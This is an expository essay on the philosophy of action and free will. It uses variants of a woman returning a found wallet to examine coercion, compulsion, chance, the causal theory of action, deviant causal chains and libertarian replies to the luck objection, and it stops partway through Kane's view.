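# When Is a Choice the Agent's Own? Internal States, Coercion and Chance

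## Background: what it means for a choice to be someone's own

People choose partly because of their internal states, such as what they want, believe and value, and what they have already decided to do. Philosophers of action, free will and moral responsibility ask when these states make a choice the agent's own (an agent is any being that acts) and what can take that ownership away.

Suppose that a woman named Mara finds a wallet on a park bench, with cash and an address in it, and returns it to its owner. In one version, Mara is honest and returns the wallet because it belongs to somebody else. In a second, a man threatens to break her arm unless she returns it. This is coercion, getting someone to do something by a threat that leaves no acceptable alternative. In a third, she has a compulsion, an inner state that she cannot resist or govern by her own judgement. She has to take every lost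 object back to where it came from, even when she is on the way to hospital with a sick child. In a fourth, she is torn about equally between her conscience and her need for rent money, and a random event in her brain leads her to return the wallet. In a fifth, someone implanted the wish to return wallets in her while she slept the night before, and she woke up with it and noticed nothing odd.

In every case, the owner gets the wallet back, and a passer-by would see Mara walk to the same door. If anyone's choices are their own, the honest return is Mara's own choice. It is less clear whether the other returns are, and the reasons for doubt vary.

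The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Personal Autonomy* (2002) observes that everything we do is a response to past and present circumstances that we do not control. Even honest Mara had parents and teachers, and she did not put the wallet on the bench. Outside influence alone therefore cannot determine whether a choice is someone's own. Some influences contribute to the way a person governs herself, while others stop her from governing herself. Philosophers largely agree that brainwashing and addiction are standard examples of the second kind, but they disagree about what exactly goes wrong in them.

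### Situation, state and chance

To compare the variants, we can model a choice as depending on the situation, the agent's internal state and chance. The situation is everything outside the agent that bears on the choice, such as the wallet, the cash and the man making the threat. The internal state is everything true of the agent at the time that helps produce the choice, which in Mara's case means her desires, beliefs, values and intentions. Chance is whatever the situation and the internal state together do not determine.

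Suppose the situation stays the same, with this bench, this much cash and nobody watching. If an honest Mara would return the wallet 95 times in 100 and a greedy Mara 10 times in 100, changing her from honest to greedy lowers the rate by 85 percentage points, so her choice depends heavily on her state. If both would return it 50 times in 100, her choice does not depend on whether she is honest or greedy, and knowing which she is would not help anyone predict it.

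Information theory offers a way to put a number on this dependence. *The Information Theory of Individuality* (2014) discusses a measure of a system's autonomy that credits the environment with as much influence as possible and counts only the remainder as the system's own:

I(Sₙ₊₁ ; Sₙ | Eₙ)

Sₙ is the state of the system at one moment, Sₙ₊₁ is its state at the next, and Eₙ is the state of the environment. The expression measures how many bits of information the system's present state adds about its next state for an observer who already knows the environment. In Mara's case, the next state is her choice, and we assume that the honest and the greedy Mara are equally likely beforehand. An observer who knows only the situation would put the chance that she returns the wallet at 52.5 percent, which leaves almost one full bit of uncertainty. Learning which Mara it is removes about 0.62 of a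 bit. In the case where both return the wallet half the time, learning which Mara it is removes no uncertainty.

The comparison goes wrong if we overlook changes in the situation. Imagine a vain Mara who returns wallets only when somebody is looking, and a contrary Mara who returns them only when nobody is. If somebody is looking half the time, each returns half the wallets she finds, and anyone who counted the returns without noting the onlookers might conclude that her character made no difference. Yet her character and the situation together determine what she does every time. Logicians call this pattern exclusive-or, and it is a standard example of two factors that predict almost nothing separately but a great deal together.

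A choice can be independent of the situation without depending on the agent's own state. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) defines "non-heteronomy" as the condition that the history of the environment does not determine the agent. If Mara returned wallets at random, she would meet this condition, because chance would determine her choice rather than the situation. The same work describes a more demanding measure of autonomy, proposed by Bertschinger and colleagues. It measures the degree to which the agent's current state determines its next one.

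The wallet variants show that even this stronger property may do little to settle whether a choice is the agent's own. Under the threat, an honest and a greedy Mara might return the wallet 99 and 98 times in 100. The threat almost entirely determines the outcome, although only because both want to keep their arms unbroken. In the random case, her state leaves her evenly balanced and chance determines what she does. But Mara returns the wallet 100 times in 100 with the compulsion and might return it only 40 times without it. The implanted wish could have just as large an effect. In these two cases the choice depends strongly on her state, yet many people would hesitate to call it hers. If they are right to hesitate, a choice needs more than dependence on the agent's state to be the agent's own. It may need a particular kind of state or, as some philosophers think about manipulation, a particular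 kind of history.

### Three senses of "own"

Some of the hesitation comes from the word "own", which covers several relations between a person and a choice. Returning the wallet can be Mara's own choice because she performs the action, because it expresses what she values, or because others can fairly hold her accountable for it.

Action is the least demanding of these. Waller (2019), in *Free Will*, a review of recent research, describes a woman named Jan who knocks an elderly pedestrian into the road. If Jan had an unexpected seizure, the shove happened to her and blaming her would be out of place, but if she knowingly charged through the crowd because she was late for a play, the shove came from something she did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Compatibilism* (2004) draws the same distinction between choosing to pick up a cup of coffee and having one's heart beat. On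 the most common theory, a movement is an intentional action when mental states such as desires and intentions cause it in the right way. By that standard, Mara acts intentionally in every version of the story, even when she walks to the door under threat, except perhaps in the compulsion version if the compulsion is strong enough to work like a seizure.

For the other two senses, philosophers often start from Gary Watson's distinction between attributability and accountability, which he called two faces of responsibility. As Levy summarizes the distinction in *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy*, an action is attributable to someone if it expresses who she is and where she stands on questions of value, and she is accountable for it if sanctions or benefits can fairly follow. We learn something about Mara's values from the honest return, but from the threatened return we learn that she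 does not want a broken arm, which is true of nearly everyone.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Moral Responsibility*, holding someone accountable involves demanding certain conduct of her and responding adversely when she falls short. This raises questions of fairness that do not arise when we ask only what an action reveals about her. A person may escape blame because she has an excuse or because she is exempt. An excuse leaves her general standing as a responsible agent intact, as when Mara took the wallet home because it looked exactly like hers. An exemption applies to someone of whom nobody could reasonably demand better behaviour in the first place.

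A dog can act without being answerable for what it does. Suppose it picks up a wallet, trots after the man who dropped it and lets go at his feet. Most people would call that something the dog did, although theorists disagree about why. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Agency* reports that Donald Davidson reserved the relevant mental states for creatures with language, while other philosophers ascribe them to animals whenever that best explains the behaviour. Harry Frankfurt argued that persons differ from other agents because only persons reflect on their motives and care which of them they act on. If he was right, the dog may want the wallet, but it doesn't consider whether that is a good thing to want. Its owner can scold it to train it, but can't fairly demand that it justify itself.

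A two-year-old who carries the wallet off to her toy box is a closer case. She acts on purpose, and her action may well show what she cares about, such as shiny clasps. But she lacks the capacities that accountability requires. If the owner misses his train because of her, she has caused that but is not morally responsible for it, meaning that she is not a fit target of praise or blame.

An adult's choice, too, can express her values without making her fully accountable for it. Suppose Mara grew up among thieves, learned from them that anyone who loses a wallet deserves to lose it, and now keeps the cash with a clear conscience. Her choice fully expresses her values. Watson allowed that blame of the accountability kind should perhaps soften when someone's circumstances made it "overwhelmingly difficult" for her to develop respect for the standards in question. It is harder to show that someone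 can be accountable for a choice that doesn't express her values. If Mara believes in honesty but keeps the money in a weak moment, she acts against her considered values, and we would ordinarily still hold her to account. A defender of the link between expression and accountability can answer that her choice does express her values, since it shows how little weight she gives honesty when the rent is due.

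Not everyone accepts this division. David Shoemaker argued in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011) that a complete theory must recognise all three conceptions of responsibility in his title, where answerability means being open to a demand for one's reasons. He gives the example of a serial killer's mother who still cares about her son although she judges him worthless. Shoemaker thought it would be pointless to ask her to justify her care because it does not rest on reasons, yet it reveals a great deal about who she is. Smith (2012), in a reply with the same title, argues that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. She holds that we are not responsible for our height or our heartbeat because it makes no sense to ask us to justify them. She treats accountability as answerability in cases where someone has violated an obligation to others, and she denies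 that attributability without answerability is responsibility at all. Smith suspects that the mother's care does reflect reasons, drawn from the years she shared with her son, since a woman who gave him up at birth would presumably not feel the same. She concedes that she sees no rational way to settle their disagreement over such examples. The dispute is about what counts as responsibility, and both sides can accept that an action may reveal something about a person that it would be pointless to ask her to justify.

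### Determinism and the main positions

Most arguments about whether anyone is ever accountable start from determinism, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens later. Waller explains it with a scenario from Nahmias and colleagues, in which a universe restarts repeatedly with the same initial conditions and laws. In every run, a woman named Jill decides to steal a necklace at the same moment, and steals it.

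If Mara lives in a deterministic universe, she returns the wallet in every exact replay of her morning. "Ninety-five times in 100" then describes a hundred mornings that differ in small ways, and "chance" in the model stands for details that nobody has listed. If determinism is false and her decision itself is undetermined, exact replays could end differently, and chance plays a real part in what she does. Even if determinism is true, Mara might have kept the wallet had she wanted or thought something different.

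There are two main reasons to see a threat here. If only one future is possible, it seems that nobody can do anything other than what she in fact does. And if the causes of an action reach back to before the agent's birth, she does not seem to be its ultimate source. Philosophers divide according to what they make of these worries:

- Compatibilism is the view that free and responsible choice can exist even if determinism is true. Most compatibilists do not think that freedom requires determinism, only that determinism would do it no harm.
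- Incompatibilism is the view that free and responsible choice cannot exist if determinism is true.
- Libertarianism, which in this debate has nothing to do with politics, is the view that we do choose freely and that this requires some choices not to be determined.
- Scepticism about responsibility is the view that nobody has the control over their choices that moral responsibility requires. Some sceptics hold it because they accept determinism, others because they think that undetermined choices would give us no better control.

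A compatibilist can credit Mara with the honest return without asking whether determinism is true. A libertarian can credit her only if determinism did not already settle the choice or the earlier choices that made her honest. A sceptic can agree that she acted and that her action expressed her honesty, and deny only that she deserves praise for it.

In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, a poll of academic philosophers in the English-speaking profession, 59 percent of 1,758 respondents accepted or leaned towards compatibilism, 19 percent libertarianism and 11 percent the view that there is no free will (PhilPapers, *Free will*). Just under 5 percent were undecided, and 2.5 percent found the question too unclear to answer. Fewer than a quarter of the invited philosophers completed the survey, so the figures may not match the profession as a whole. The figures also concern free will rather than moral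 responsibility, and some compatibilists think that a person can be morally responsible without the freedom to do otherwise. Opinion had moved little since the 2009 survey. Among comparable departments, compatibilism rose from 59 to 63 percent, libertarianism fell from 14 to 13, and the denial of free will fell from 12 to 10.

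## When internal states turn a movement into an action

Compatibilists, libertarians and sceptics can agree that Mara does something when she returns the wallet, and that a person whose arm jerks in a seizure does not. From outside, the two arms may move in the same way. Hu (2020), in *Reasons-Responsiveness, Action and Control*, introduces the puzzle with Wittgenstein's question of what remains of raising one's arm once we take away the arm's going up. According to the most widely held answer, the causal or standard theory of action, a movement is an action only if internal states that make sense of it, such as a desire and a belief, cause it in the right way.

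Davidson's 1963 paper, reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), gave the theory its modern form. Davidson calls the pair of states behind an action its "primary reason": a favourable attitude towards actions with a certain property, and a belief that this action has that property. Mara favours giving people back what belongs to them, and she believes that carrying the wallet to this address will do so. The attitude need not be a considered judgement. In Davidson's example, a man may have a lifelong yen to drink a can of paint without ever thinking it worth doing.

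One action can have many descriptions, and a reason may explain the action under only some of them. In Davidson's example, he flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and unknowingly alerts a prowler, which are four descriptions of one action. Wanting the light on explains why he flipped the switch, but not why he alerted the prowler. Similarly, if Mara rings the owner's bell and wakes his baby, waking the baby is something she does, but not intentionally.

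### Why a reason must be a cause

*Reasons, actions, and the will* recounts that when Davidson wrote his paper, many of his contemporaries were convinced that reasons could not be causes. They thought a reason explains an action by showing its point. A. I. Melden's example was a driver who raises his arm to signal a turn. Once we see the movement as signalling and know the rules of the road, we understand it, and looking for causes seems irrelevant.

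Davidson replied that someone can have a reason for an action, and perform the action, without performing it for that reason. Suppose Mara believes in honesty and also hopes that the wallet's owner, a shopkeeper, will offer her a job. Each attitude gives her a reason to return the wallet, but she may return it only because she hopes for the job. We could not tell which reason she acted on from a list of her reasons and a description of what she did. Davidson concluded that the reason she acted on is the one that caused her to act. The same difficulty arises with Melden's driver, who may know that he ought to signal, and raise his arm at the right moment, but do it to wave to a friend.

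The view that motives are causes also helps explain how people can be wrong about their own reasons. Davidson imagines a man who wants to save Charles pain and also wants him out of the way, and who poisons him. The man may sincerely believe that he acted from mercy and be mistaken. On this view, he is wrong about which motive caused him to act.

Critics objected that a cause must be logically distinct from its effect, but wanting to turn on the light and turning on the light seem connected in meaning. Davidson answered that any such connection holds between descriptions of the events, not between the events themselves. "The cause of the fire caused the fire" is true by its wording alone, but it still describes one event causing another.

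Other critics objected that causes seem to require laws, and no law makes everyone with a given reason act on it. Davidson accepted that there are no strict laws about reasons, but held that a causal claim requires only that some law covers the two events under some description. For example, a hurricane reported on page 5 of Tuesday's *Times* may cause a catastrophe reported on page 13 of Wednesday's *Tribune*, but the law that covers them isn't about page numbers. Likewise, the law that covers Mara's reason and her action might be about neurons and muscles.

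Davidson challenged other philosophers to find a better account than the causal one, which he thought was the best available "failing a satisfactory alternative". Some philosophers still defend accounts on which a reason reveals the agent's goal without causing the action. They need another way to distinguish a reason Mara merely had from the reason she acted on. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers of action reject these accounts.

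### Intentions and decisions

In 1963, Davidson thought that describing the intention with which someone acts was only a way of redescribing the action in terms of its reasons. He later decided he had been wrong and came to treat intending as more basic. Part of the problem with his earlier view is that people intend things long before they do them. If Mara decides on Monday to return the wallet on Saturday, she has that intention from Monday on, before there is any action to redescribe.

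Michael Bratman, Alfred Mele and other philosophers argue that an intention is a different kind of state from any combination of desires and beliefs. Intentions have their own role in planning and in starting and guiding action. Mara can rationally want both to return the wallet on Saturday and to spend the whole day in bed, but it would be irrational to intend both. Once she intends to return the wallet, she can also stop asking whether to do so and look up the bus times. A desire and a belief might leave her undecided because, as Davidson himself pointed out, someone may want a thing, believe that a certain action is the best way to get it, and still fail to connect the two.

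The theory has some trouble explaining how decisions themselves can be actions. If deciding to return the wallet is an action only when Mara first intends to decide to return it, she must already have made up her mind before she decides. Mele proposes that she begins with an intention to settle what to do about the wallet. When she decides to return it, she carries out that intention, so her decision is intentional under the description "settling the question". Pamela Hieronymi instead thinks that we control our decisions differently from our bodily movements, through an ability to form and revise our view of things.

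Some choices lead to no movement. Jennifer Hornsby (2004), in *Agency and Actions*, imagines a woman who spoils a show because she wants revenge on its producer. She might put a sleeping tablet in the star's drink, or she might fail to turn up. The same explanation fits both versions, but in the second there is no movement for her desire to cause. In reply to a related argument, Randolph Clarke says that someone who intentionally omits to do something usually has an intention not to do it, which plays an important causal role. He also doubts that a theory of action has to cover omissions. If he is right, the theory can stand, but it accounts for only part of what people do intentionally.

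### When the cause works in the wrong way

In a 1973 essay, Davidson described a climber who is holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. His desire and belief so unnerve him that his hand loosens and the other man falls. They give him a reason to loosen his hold and cause him to do so, but he does not let go intentionally. Philosophers call this kind of causal link between mental state and movement a deviant causal chain.

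The chain can also go wrong after the agent has acted. In a case that Davidson takes from Daniel Bennett, a man shoots at his victim and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. The man certainly fired on purpose, but we may doubt that he killed on purpose. David Armstrong suggested that events must roughly follow the agent's plan, and this man planned for the bullet, not a stampede, to kill his victim. Armstrong's suggestion does not help with the climber, because in that case the chain goes wrong between the man's internal states and the movement of his hand.

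Adding another state to the chain doesn't solve the problem, because the theory would still have to explain how that state produces the movement. Davidson considered requiring that the climber's belief and want first cause a further want, to loosen his hold, but he replied that we would then have to ask how the further want caused the loosening. An intention raises the same question, since the climber could form the intention to let go and be so unnerved by forming it that his hold loosens.

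One proposal is that an intention must guide the movement throughout. If the climber were letting go on purpose and the rope caught on his glove, he would shake it free. If he changed his mind halfway, he would tighten his grip. He makes no such corrections when his hand opens from nerves, so the proposal correctly implies that he did not let go intentionally. It has more difficulty with very quick movements, such as snapping one's fingers, which may be over before any correction could take effect. A defender can answer that the intention controls these movements in advance, by fixing which fingers move and how hard.

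That answer leads to a second proposal, that the movement must be sensitive to the content of the intention. If the climber had meant to let the rope out slowly, or to open only his left hand, an intentional movement would have differed to match. But the loosening of his grip depends on how frightening his thought was, and hardly at all on what he meant to do. If he had intended to cut the rope with a knife, he might have been just as horrified, and his grip would have loosened in the same way.

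Both proposals deal well with the climber, but a different kind of case raises a problem for them. In *Agency and Alienation*, Hornsby considers a neuroscientist who intervenes between a person's trying to raise his arm and the arm's going up. Suppose the scientist produces whatever movement the person is trying to make, and corrects it along the way. The movement is then both guided and sensitive, but it may seem that the scientist raised the arm. We could rule out causal chains that run through somebody else's choices. This would still allow an electronic implant that carried the same signals past a damaged nerve, which is presumably the right result, since the patient would still be moving his own arm. But the rule relies on the idea of choosing to do something, which the theory was supposed to explain in terms of states and causes.

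Hornsby therefore stops trying to define action in terms that do not already involve it. On her account, someone raises her arm intentionally if she exercises her capacity to raise it by trying to, and the arm rises because she tries. The climber has the capacity to open his hand, but he does not exercise it when he loses his nerve. Hornsby admits that the account is circular, because a capacity to raise one's arm at will is already a capacity to act.

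Davidson, too, despaired of spelling out how attitudes must cause actions. He thought a complete statement would amount to a law that people in certain conditions always perform a certain kind of intentional action, and he did not believe anyone could state such a law without broad exceptions. Others are more hopeful. Alvin Goldman left the task to empirical science, and Hu tries to solve the problem with a new account of control. Guidance and sensitivity are enough to separate the climber's accident from an ordinary act of letting go. The neuroscientist case is mainly a problem for those who want to define action without mentioning agents.

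### Does the theory leave out the agent?

Solving the problem of deviant chains would still leave another objection. Velleman (1992), in *What Happens When Someone Acts?*, argued that the standard theory leaves out the agent. His examples include an addict who injects heroin although she knows it would be better to resist, and a person who says that it was her resentment speaking, not her. In these cases, desires and beliefs cause what the person does without a deviant chain, but the person does not seem fully involved. Velleman thought that an agent can disown any of the ordinary attitudes that move her. If so, no set of them can amount to her taking part, and the theory describes at best a defective kind of action.

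Velleman looked for a state that could play the agent's part, so that he would not have to treat the agent as a cause over and above her states, as believers in agent causation do. He proposed the desire to act in accordance with reasons. When Mara weighs her conscience against the rent, this desire adds its force to whichever motive seems to have the better reasons behind it. She can step back from her greed and ask whether she ought to act on it. But she cannot disown the desire to act on reasons while she is deliberating, because it is already moving her when she asks whether there is a good reason to be moved by it.

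Mele objects that no desire could be the agent, because agents deliberate, decide and act, and desires do none of these things. He also denies that the agent is missing from Velleman's examples. The addict takes part in what she does, though defectively, much as someone who limps is still walking. For Mele, a human agent is simply a human being who acts. The standard theory explains what it is to act intentionally, and it does not also have to explain what it is to act wholeheartedly or with self-control.

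Hornsby thinks Velleman conceded too much to the standard theory. If a chain of states and events leaves out the agent, it must leave her out when she is addicted or depressed as well as when she is well. It would be odd for the theory to work only for people whose agency is impaired. Adding another state can't repair the theory, because that state would be one more link in the same chain. Hornsby imagines a woman named Jane who learns all about the nerve impulses that precede an arm movement, from an account that never mentions an organism. Jane could explain how the arm comes to move, but she would find no one in the account who moves it.

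Hornsby allows that actions have causal explanations, but denies that these explanations work by linking items inside a person to that person's bodily movements. When we ask why someone offered a friend aspirin, we want to learn something about her, such as that she wanted to relieve his headache, rather than why an event of aspirin-offering took place.

Hornsby notes in a footnote that she and Mele both deny that any single state distinguishes agency at its best, and both think that some of Velleman's difficulties disappear once we recognise that the agent is a human being who acts. They disagree about whether an agent's acting consists in her states causing her movements.

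Himmelreich points out in *The Disappearing Agent as an Exclusion Problem* that many versions of the objection assume that if Mara's states caused the wallet's return, then Mara did not. (Derk Pereboom's objection of the same name is instead about who settles a choice when the agent's motives are evenly balanced.) Goldman rejected the assumption and held that an agent and her wants can both cause what she does. This is plausible, since we can say that a storm flattened a barn and also that its winds did, without supposing that the two compete. Goldman's view does not fully answer Hornsby, who also thinks that we should not look for agency in inner states at all.

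Mele seems to be right that the addict acts when she injects the drug. She prepares the syringe, finds a vein and steadies her hand, so her injection is unlike the climber's slip. Velleman's examples show that people do things they do not endorse. That is a reason to ask which of a person's states reflect her own point of view, as Frankfurt did in his work on higher-order desires and Bratman in his work on policies, but not a reason to deny that she acts.

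### How much mind an action needs

People do many things without thinking, such as changing gear or answering a friend in conversation. Some philosophers conclude that much human action involves no mental representation, an inner state that stands for a goal or a way the world might be. They think trained dispositions and the situation explain such behaviour more simply.

Defenders of the standard theory reply that the relevant states need not be conscious. Davidson thought that a cook who adds spice to a stew to improve the taste could be acting intentionally even if she was not aware of her reasons at the time, provided that she would have reasoned from them if she had been aware of them. Habits also tend to serve longer plans. A driver may change gear without thinking on the way to a town she has not yet reached, but it is hard to explain her journey without supposing that she represents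 the town in some way.

Some accounts extend agency to creatures much simpler than humans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes intentional action from purposeful activity, such as that of the spider in Frankfurt's example. In 2009, Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues proposed a still lower threshold, which they called minimal agency. A minimal agent is a unified thing, distinct from its environment, that does something by itself in accordance with a goal or norm. They thought that even bacteria qualify. A bacterium regulates its exchanges with its surroundings in ways that keep it alive, whereas a grain of sand in the same water only drifts. The bacterium's goal is to continue existing, although it has no representation of that goal. The standard theory is compatible with this proposal if we take the theory to cover only intentional action.

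Daniel Dennett offered a different test, based on what he called the intentional stance. Taking this stance towards something means predicting its behaviour by treating it as if it has beliefs and desires and acts sensibly in light of them. On this view, we can appropriately attribute beliefs and desires to a creature when doing so predicts its behaviour successfully. Most defenders of the standard theory are realists, who require the creature to actually have internal states that represent the world.

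The two views differ over the dog that returned the wallet. We might predict its behaviour by supposing that it wants the man to have his wallet back. But Kim Sterelny has argued that a drive, which need not represent anything, can sometimes explain behaviour as well as a desire can. A drive to retrieve dropped objects might do so here. We could learn more by blocking the dog's way with a fence and seeing whether it looks for a gap. If it does, attributing a desire becomes more useful, and for Dennett that is enough. A realist will treat the detour as evidence but still ask what is happening inside the dog. The causal theory fits more naturally with realism, because a desire has to exist in order to cause anything. A follower of Dennett can answer that something in the dog causes its movements, whether or not it divides neatly into a desire and a belief.

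Mara meets even the realist's standard in all five versions of the story, including the one with the compulsion. She wants to put the wallet back where it came from, believes this is the way there, and would take another street if the road were closed. The compulsion and the implanted wish guide her movements equally well, whereas a seizure would not guide them at all. Davidson recognised that the nature of an agent's beliefs and desires, and how he acquired them, may affect how free he is, but he placed those questions on "a different and more sophisticated level". On his theory, every return is Mara's own in the sense that she performs it. The theory leaves open whether the return expresses what she values and whether anyone may fairly hold her accountable for it.

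## Choices that nothing in the agent settles

When Mara is torn between returning a wallet out of conscience and keeping the money for rent, and a random event in her brain leads her to return it, she still acts on purpose and from her own motive. But an identical Mara in identical circumstances might have kept the money, so it is unclear what the owner should thank her for. Many compatibilists have concluded that chance can only weaken a person's control over her choices. Their argument is a serious problem for libertarians, whose view requires some free choices to be undetermined.

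### The case against chance

David Hume gave the argument in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) and again in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748). He observed that actions are soon over, but the people we praise and blame for them remain. An action can therefore count for or against someone only if it came from something lasting in that person, such as character. Hume thought our habits of blame fit this account. We blame people less for acting hastily than for acting after deliberation, and we stop blaming those who repent and reform.

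The most detailed version comes from Hobart (1934), in *Free Will as Involving Determination and Inconceivable Without It*. (R. E. Hobart was the pen name of Dickinson Miller.) It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. To praise or blame someone for an act is to judge what that person is like.
2. An act supports such a judgement only so far as it comes from what the person is like.
3. So far as an act is undetermined, it does not come from what the person is like.
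4. Therefore, so far as an act is undetermined, the person deserves neither praise nor blame for it.

Hobart supports the first premise with the way people reproach themselves. When they say "How thoughtless!" or "How selfish!", they attribute to themselves a bad trait they had when they acted. Praise works the same way, since calling someone a good friend or a hard worker describes her qualities with approval. The second premise explains why we withhold praise when a good result was an accident.

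To support the third premise, Hobart imagines a freakish demon who throws a decision into a man's mind from outside. The decision has nothing to do with what the man is, cares for or feels allegiance to. Hobart argues that an uncaused decision would be just like this, even without a demon. It would be as if the man's legs suddenly sprang up and carried him off where he did not prefer to go.

Hobart allowed that people's actions might include slight undetermined swervings, and he did not claim that determinism is true. He claimed only that these swervings reduce freedom in proportion to their size. On this view, if Mara's character almost fixes what she does, the choice is almost entirely hers.

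Hobart rejects the suggestion that an undetermined decision comes from a person's inmost self, which stands apart from her motives and chooses between them. He argues that a self without motives or tendencies would be neither good nor bad, so there would be nothing in it to praise. If we call the self good because it chose well, we imply that the choice came from its goodness, and so we have given it a character after all. He illustrates the mistake with a story about German villagers who asked whether there wasn't a horse inside a steam engine, even after their pastor had explained the engine to them part by part.

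A. J. Ayer put the argument as a dilemma in *Freedom and Necessity* (1954). Either it is an accident that a person chooses as she does, or it is not. If it is an accident, it is irrational to hold her responsible. If it is not, there is presumably a causal explanation of her choice, which leads back to determinism. She might answer that the choice comes from her character, and that she is responsible for her character because she made it. Ayer then asks how she came to make herself one sort of person rather than another. If she mentions her strength of will, he asks how her will became that strong. Each time, the answer must be that it was an accident or that it was not.

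The first premise is open to doubt because we also blame people for acting out of character. If Mara has been honest all her life but once keeps someone else's wallet, the owner will not excuse her just because she isn't usually like that. Hobart can answer that she had it in her to do it. But then her "character" includes whatever led to that single act, and it is no longer clear that blame must concern something lasting, as Hume thought it must. The rest of the argument needs only the weaker claim that we can't credit or blame an agent for an act unless it came from something in her, even if only at the time.

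### Causes that do not necessitate

Philippa Foot and Elizabeth Anscombe both gave reasons to reject the third premise. In *Free Will as Involving Determinism* (1957), Foot argued that we can explain an action by its motive without supposing that the motive made any other action impossible. Saying that Mara returned the wallet because she is honest does not commit us to a law that anyone exactly like her, in the same position, would always do the same. An undetermined action can therefore still have a motive, unlike the springing of the legs in Hobart's example.

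Foot also questioned Ayer's use of the word "accident". We ordinarily contrast doing something by accident with choosing to do it. A man who knocks over a cup while reaching for the salt does so by accident, even if earlier events made it inevitable. The claim that someone chose by accident is therefore puzzling, and the absence of a sufficient cause is not enough to make it true.

Anscombe made a more general point in *Causality and Determination* (1971). She held that an effect is something that comes from its cause but need not follow from it inevitably. A doctor may know that a patient caught a disease from his brother without believing that everyone exposed in the same way must fall ill. Anscombe also used the physicist Richard Feynman's example of a bomb wired to a Geiger counter near radioactive material. The bomb will go off if the counter reaches a certain reading, and nothing determines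 whether it will reach that reading. If the bomb explodes, the radioactive material has still caused the explosion.

If Foot and Anscombe are right, an undetermined act can come from what a person is like. The extent to which chance makes a choice less the agent's own then depends on how it enters the choice. Suppose an honest Mara returns the wallet in 95 out of 100 exact replays of her morning. In one case, her honesty would lead her to return it every time, but Hobart's demon takes over in 10 of the replays and tosses a coin. Her honesty then produces 90 returns, and the demon produces the other five and all five failures. In the other case, there is no demon, and her honesty moves her in 95 replays and her need for money in the other five. The frequencies are the same, but in the first case a tenth of the decisions come from nothing in Mara, while in the second all of them come from her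 own motives.

Hobart's rule of proportion fits the demon case well, but it is less clear how to apply it when chance only affects which of Mara's own motives moves her. A defender of Hobart can reply that her honesty explains why she returned the wallet, but nothing about her explains why she returned it rather than keeping it, since her need for money was just as real in the replays where it did not move her. Anscombe herself did not think indeterminism was enough for freedom. She took freedom to involve at least the power to act according to an idea.

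### Picking, tossing a coin and being torn

Sometimes it does not matter that nothing explains why a person took one option rather than another. A shopper in front of a row of identical tins of soup has a reason to take a tin but no reason to take one rather than another. In *Picking and Choosing* (1977), Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser called what she does "picking" and kept "choosing" for selecting something for a reason. People pick without difficulty, unlike the donkey in the old philosophical example, which starves between two equal piles of hay.

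If a random event in the shopper's brain directs her hand to the tin on the left, she has still bought soup because she wanted soup. Chance settles only which tin she takes, and she had no reason to prefer either. Praising or blaming her for taking the left tin would be silly, but nobody would say she had lost control of her shopping.

Tossing a coin to decide is a different case, because the agent chooses the procedure but not the result. If two friends want Mara's spare concert ticket, she may toss a coin because she thinks it the fairest way to decide who gets it. She is answerable for choosing that procedure. If she tossed a coin over whether to return the wallet, its owner could object to the toss even if it came up in favour of returning it.

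When Mara is torn, she tries to make up her mind and then decides. This differs from picking because her options, unlike the tins, are not interchangeable. The choice matters a great deal, and her reasons on each side are of different kinds. It also differs from tossing a coin because she has not agreed to leave the matter to chance. A critic will say that if her decision is undetermined, it is no better than a coin toss inside her head that she never chose to make.

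### Rewinding the world

Peter van Inwagen, himself a libertarian, offered the best-known reason for taking that criticism seriously. *Van Inwagen's Libertarianism* quotes the passage from his *Free Will Remains a Mystery* (2000). In it, Alice has to tell the truth or lie, and nothing determines which she will do. After she decides, God many times returns the universe to exactly its state shortly before the decision and lets it run forward again. After 100 replays, counting the original decision, Alice has told the truth 53 times and lied 48 times. After 1,000 replays, the figures are 493 and 508.

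A fair coin tossed 1,001 times would usually give a split at least as uneven as that. Van Inwagen thinks that anyone watching the figures build up would become convinced that the next outcome was a matter of chance. The next replay starts from the same state as the original decision, and the later replays cannot have changed what the original was like, so if the next outcome is a matter of chance, the original was too.

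The argument also works when the split is uneven. *The replay argument against agential control* (Pruss, 2022) describes a version in which one option comes up in 30 percent of the replays. A proportion that settles between 0 and 1 is only one of the three possible results it considers. If Alice told the truth every time, we would suspect that something determined her choice after all. If the proportion never settled down, her choice would have no stable probability. Behaviour without even a statistical pattern does not look any more like control, though a libertarian might welcome this result because it would make her less like a coin.

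Mark Balaguer replies that the figures leave out who is choosing. In his example, which Pereboom's *Responsibility, Agency, and the Disappearing Agent Objection* discusses at length, a man named Ralph is torn between staying in the small town of Mayberry and moving to New York. He would like to play for the Giants and star on Broadway, but he would also like to marry Robbi Anna and manage the local hot-dog restaurant. Balaguer accepts that Ralph would choose each option in about 50 of 100 replays. But he says that in every replay Ralph himself chooses, consciously and on purpose, and nothing outside his conscious reasons and thought influences him. Balaguer thinks that someone with evenly balanced reasons could not hope for more control than that.

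This reply shows that the figures alone do not settle the matter, because free choices between balanced motives, if they are possible, might produce the same figures as a coin toss. But Shabo, in *Why Free Will Remains a Mystery*, argues that libertarians cannot plausibly distinguish the undetermined actions they count as free from openly randomised outcomes, which nobody counts as free. To answer him, a libertarian has to explain what the agent contributes to an undetermined choice that a randomiser would not.

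### Kane's businesswoman

Robert Kane developed one of the most influential explanations, in work that includes *Free Will: New Perspectives on an Ancient Problem*. He allows that a free choice can be determined. When Martin Luther broke with the Church in Rome, he reportedly said that he could do no other. Kane accepts that this may have been literally true and that Luther may still have been fully responsible, provided he had helped to form his character through earlier choices.

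Those earlier choices cannot all have followed inevitably from a character he already had. If they had, he would have needed still earlier choices to make him responsible for that character, and so on back to before he was born. Kane concludes that a responsible person's life must include some undetermined choices, which he calls "self-forming actions". He is responding to Ayer, who thought that anyone who claimed to have made her own character would have to trace it back to determined causes or to accidents. Kane therefore has to show that a self-forming action can be undetermined without being an accident.

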